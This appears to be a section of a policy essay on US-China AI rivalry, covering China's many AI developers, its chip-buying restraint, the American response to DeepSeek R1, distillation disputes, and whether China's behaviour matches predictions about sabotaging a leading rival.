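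China's AI effort does not depend on a single company either. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of capable Chinese ones. That many developers would be harder to stop through sabotage, although chip shortages affect them all.

### What do Chinese leaders think of an American lead?

Chinese officials have said little in public about what they would do if the United States reached AGI first. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI and did not threaten to stop anyone from developing the technology.

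China's official policy concentrates on using AI widely. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for AI agents and AI-enabled devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The scholar Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to apply AI across the economy and are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026). According to American Affairs, the most influential view in China treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. Another school of thought expects AGI to come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, rather than from ever larger language models.

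In CNAS's more qualified account, AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence.

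These statements are limited evidence, because a government that feared a decisive American lead might not want to admit it. China's decisions about chips are more informative because they involve sacrifices. If Chinese leaders had expected the race to end within a year or two, with the winner dominating the world, they would have had strong reasons to buy every H200 they could. Instead, they restricted purchases and accepted slower AI progress to help their own chipmakers. That suggests they expect a long competition, although they allowed some H200 purchases for training, which shows that they also care about keeping up.

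### The American reaction to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before answering. Its scores on mathematics and programming tests roughly matched those of the best reasoning model OpenAI had released by then. The news reduced the value of American technology stocks by about $1 trillion, according to Gul. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

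The comparison with Sputnik was loose. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States had, while DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company was closer behind than many Americans had assumed. Its efficient training also made investors doubt that developers would need to buy so many chips.

As with Sputnik, some of the best-known American measures had begun before the alarm. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. On 23 January, Trump ordered officials to write a national AI plan. Markets fell on 27 January.

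The White House published the finished plan in July 2025. It promised faster permits for data centres, encouraged American companies to release open models, and called for stronger enforcement of chip export controls. Of these measures, the support for open models looks most like a response to DeepSeek. In August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models in more than five years. By then, several federal agencies and states had banned DeepSeek from official devices.

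American officials have since turned their attention to the imitation of American models. Within days of R1's success, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. The White House has issued a memorandum on the practice, and members of Congress have proposed a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. IAPS, an AI policy research institute, thinks these steps leave gaps.

Anthropic says that distillation and evasion of the chip controls have kept China so close behind, and argues that stopping both could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The company competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from such measures. Its language also illustrates Mueller's worry about overselling AI to a nervous rival, since a Chinese official who read that such a lead by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous" might reasonably wonder what the United States would do with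 it.

Americans responded to R1 by racing harder and trying to deny China the means to catch up. But they were still ahead, so their reaction is weak evidence of what the United States would do if China took a clear lead in AI.

### Does China's conduct fit the historical pattern?

China has raced with fewer chips, imitated American models, built up its own suppliers and put pressure on Washington over minerals. It has also kept talking to Washington. CNAS notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Earlier lagging powers also pursued several peaceful responses at once.

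Wide adoption could help China counter an American lead in AI. If a country gains most from AI by using it in factories, offices and armed forces, China could cancel much of the American advantage by using slightly weaker models more effectively. If the advantage comes instead from AI that speeds up its own development, wide adoption will do much less to help China keep up.

Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, published by an advocacy group aligned with Trump, accuses China of being a fast follower that steals American technology and sabotages its development. Proof of sabotage would matter more here than proof of theft, because stealing a model helps the follower catch up, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disrupt the leader's work. The public evidence is much stronger for imitation than for sabotage, although successful sabotage might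 remain secret.

China probably has the means for at least some sabotage, since a country does not need the best AI to disrupt a rival's data centre. In June, CNAS (2026) argued that officials should judge Chinese AI systems by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are, because these systems can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks.

So far, though, the gap has been too small to show much about how China would act if it feared a decisive American lead. A country that expects to match today's best American model in seven months has good reason to wait. Supporters and critics of MAIM would both expect restraint in that position, so China's restraint doesn't show which side is right.

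The gap in months is also a poor measure of the danger, because its importance depends on how fast the leader is advancing. At a steady pace, a seven-month gap leaves the follower a model or two behind, but the same gap would matter far more if AI began to speed up the leader's research. A stronger test of how a lagging power responds would come if the American lead kept growing and Chinese leaders believed they could no longer catch up.
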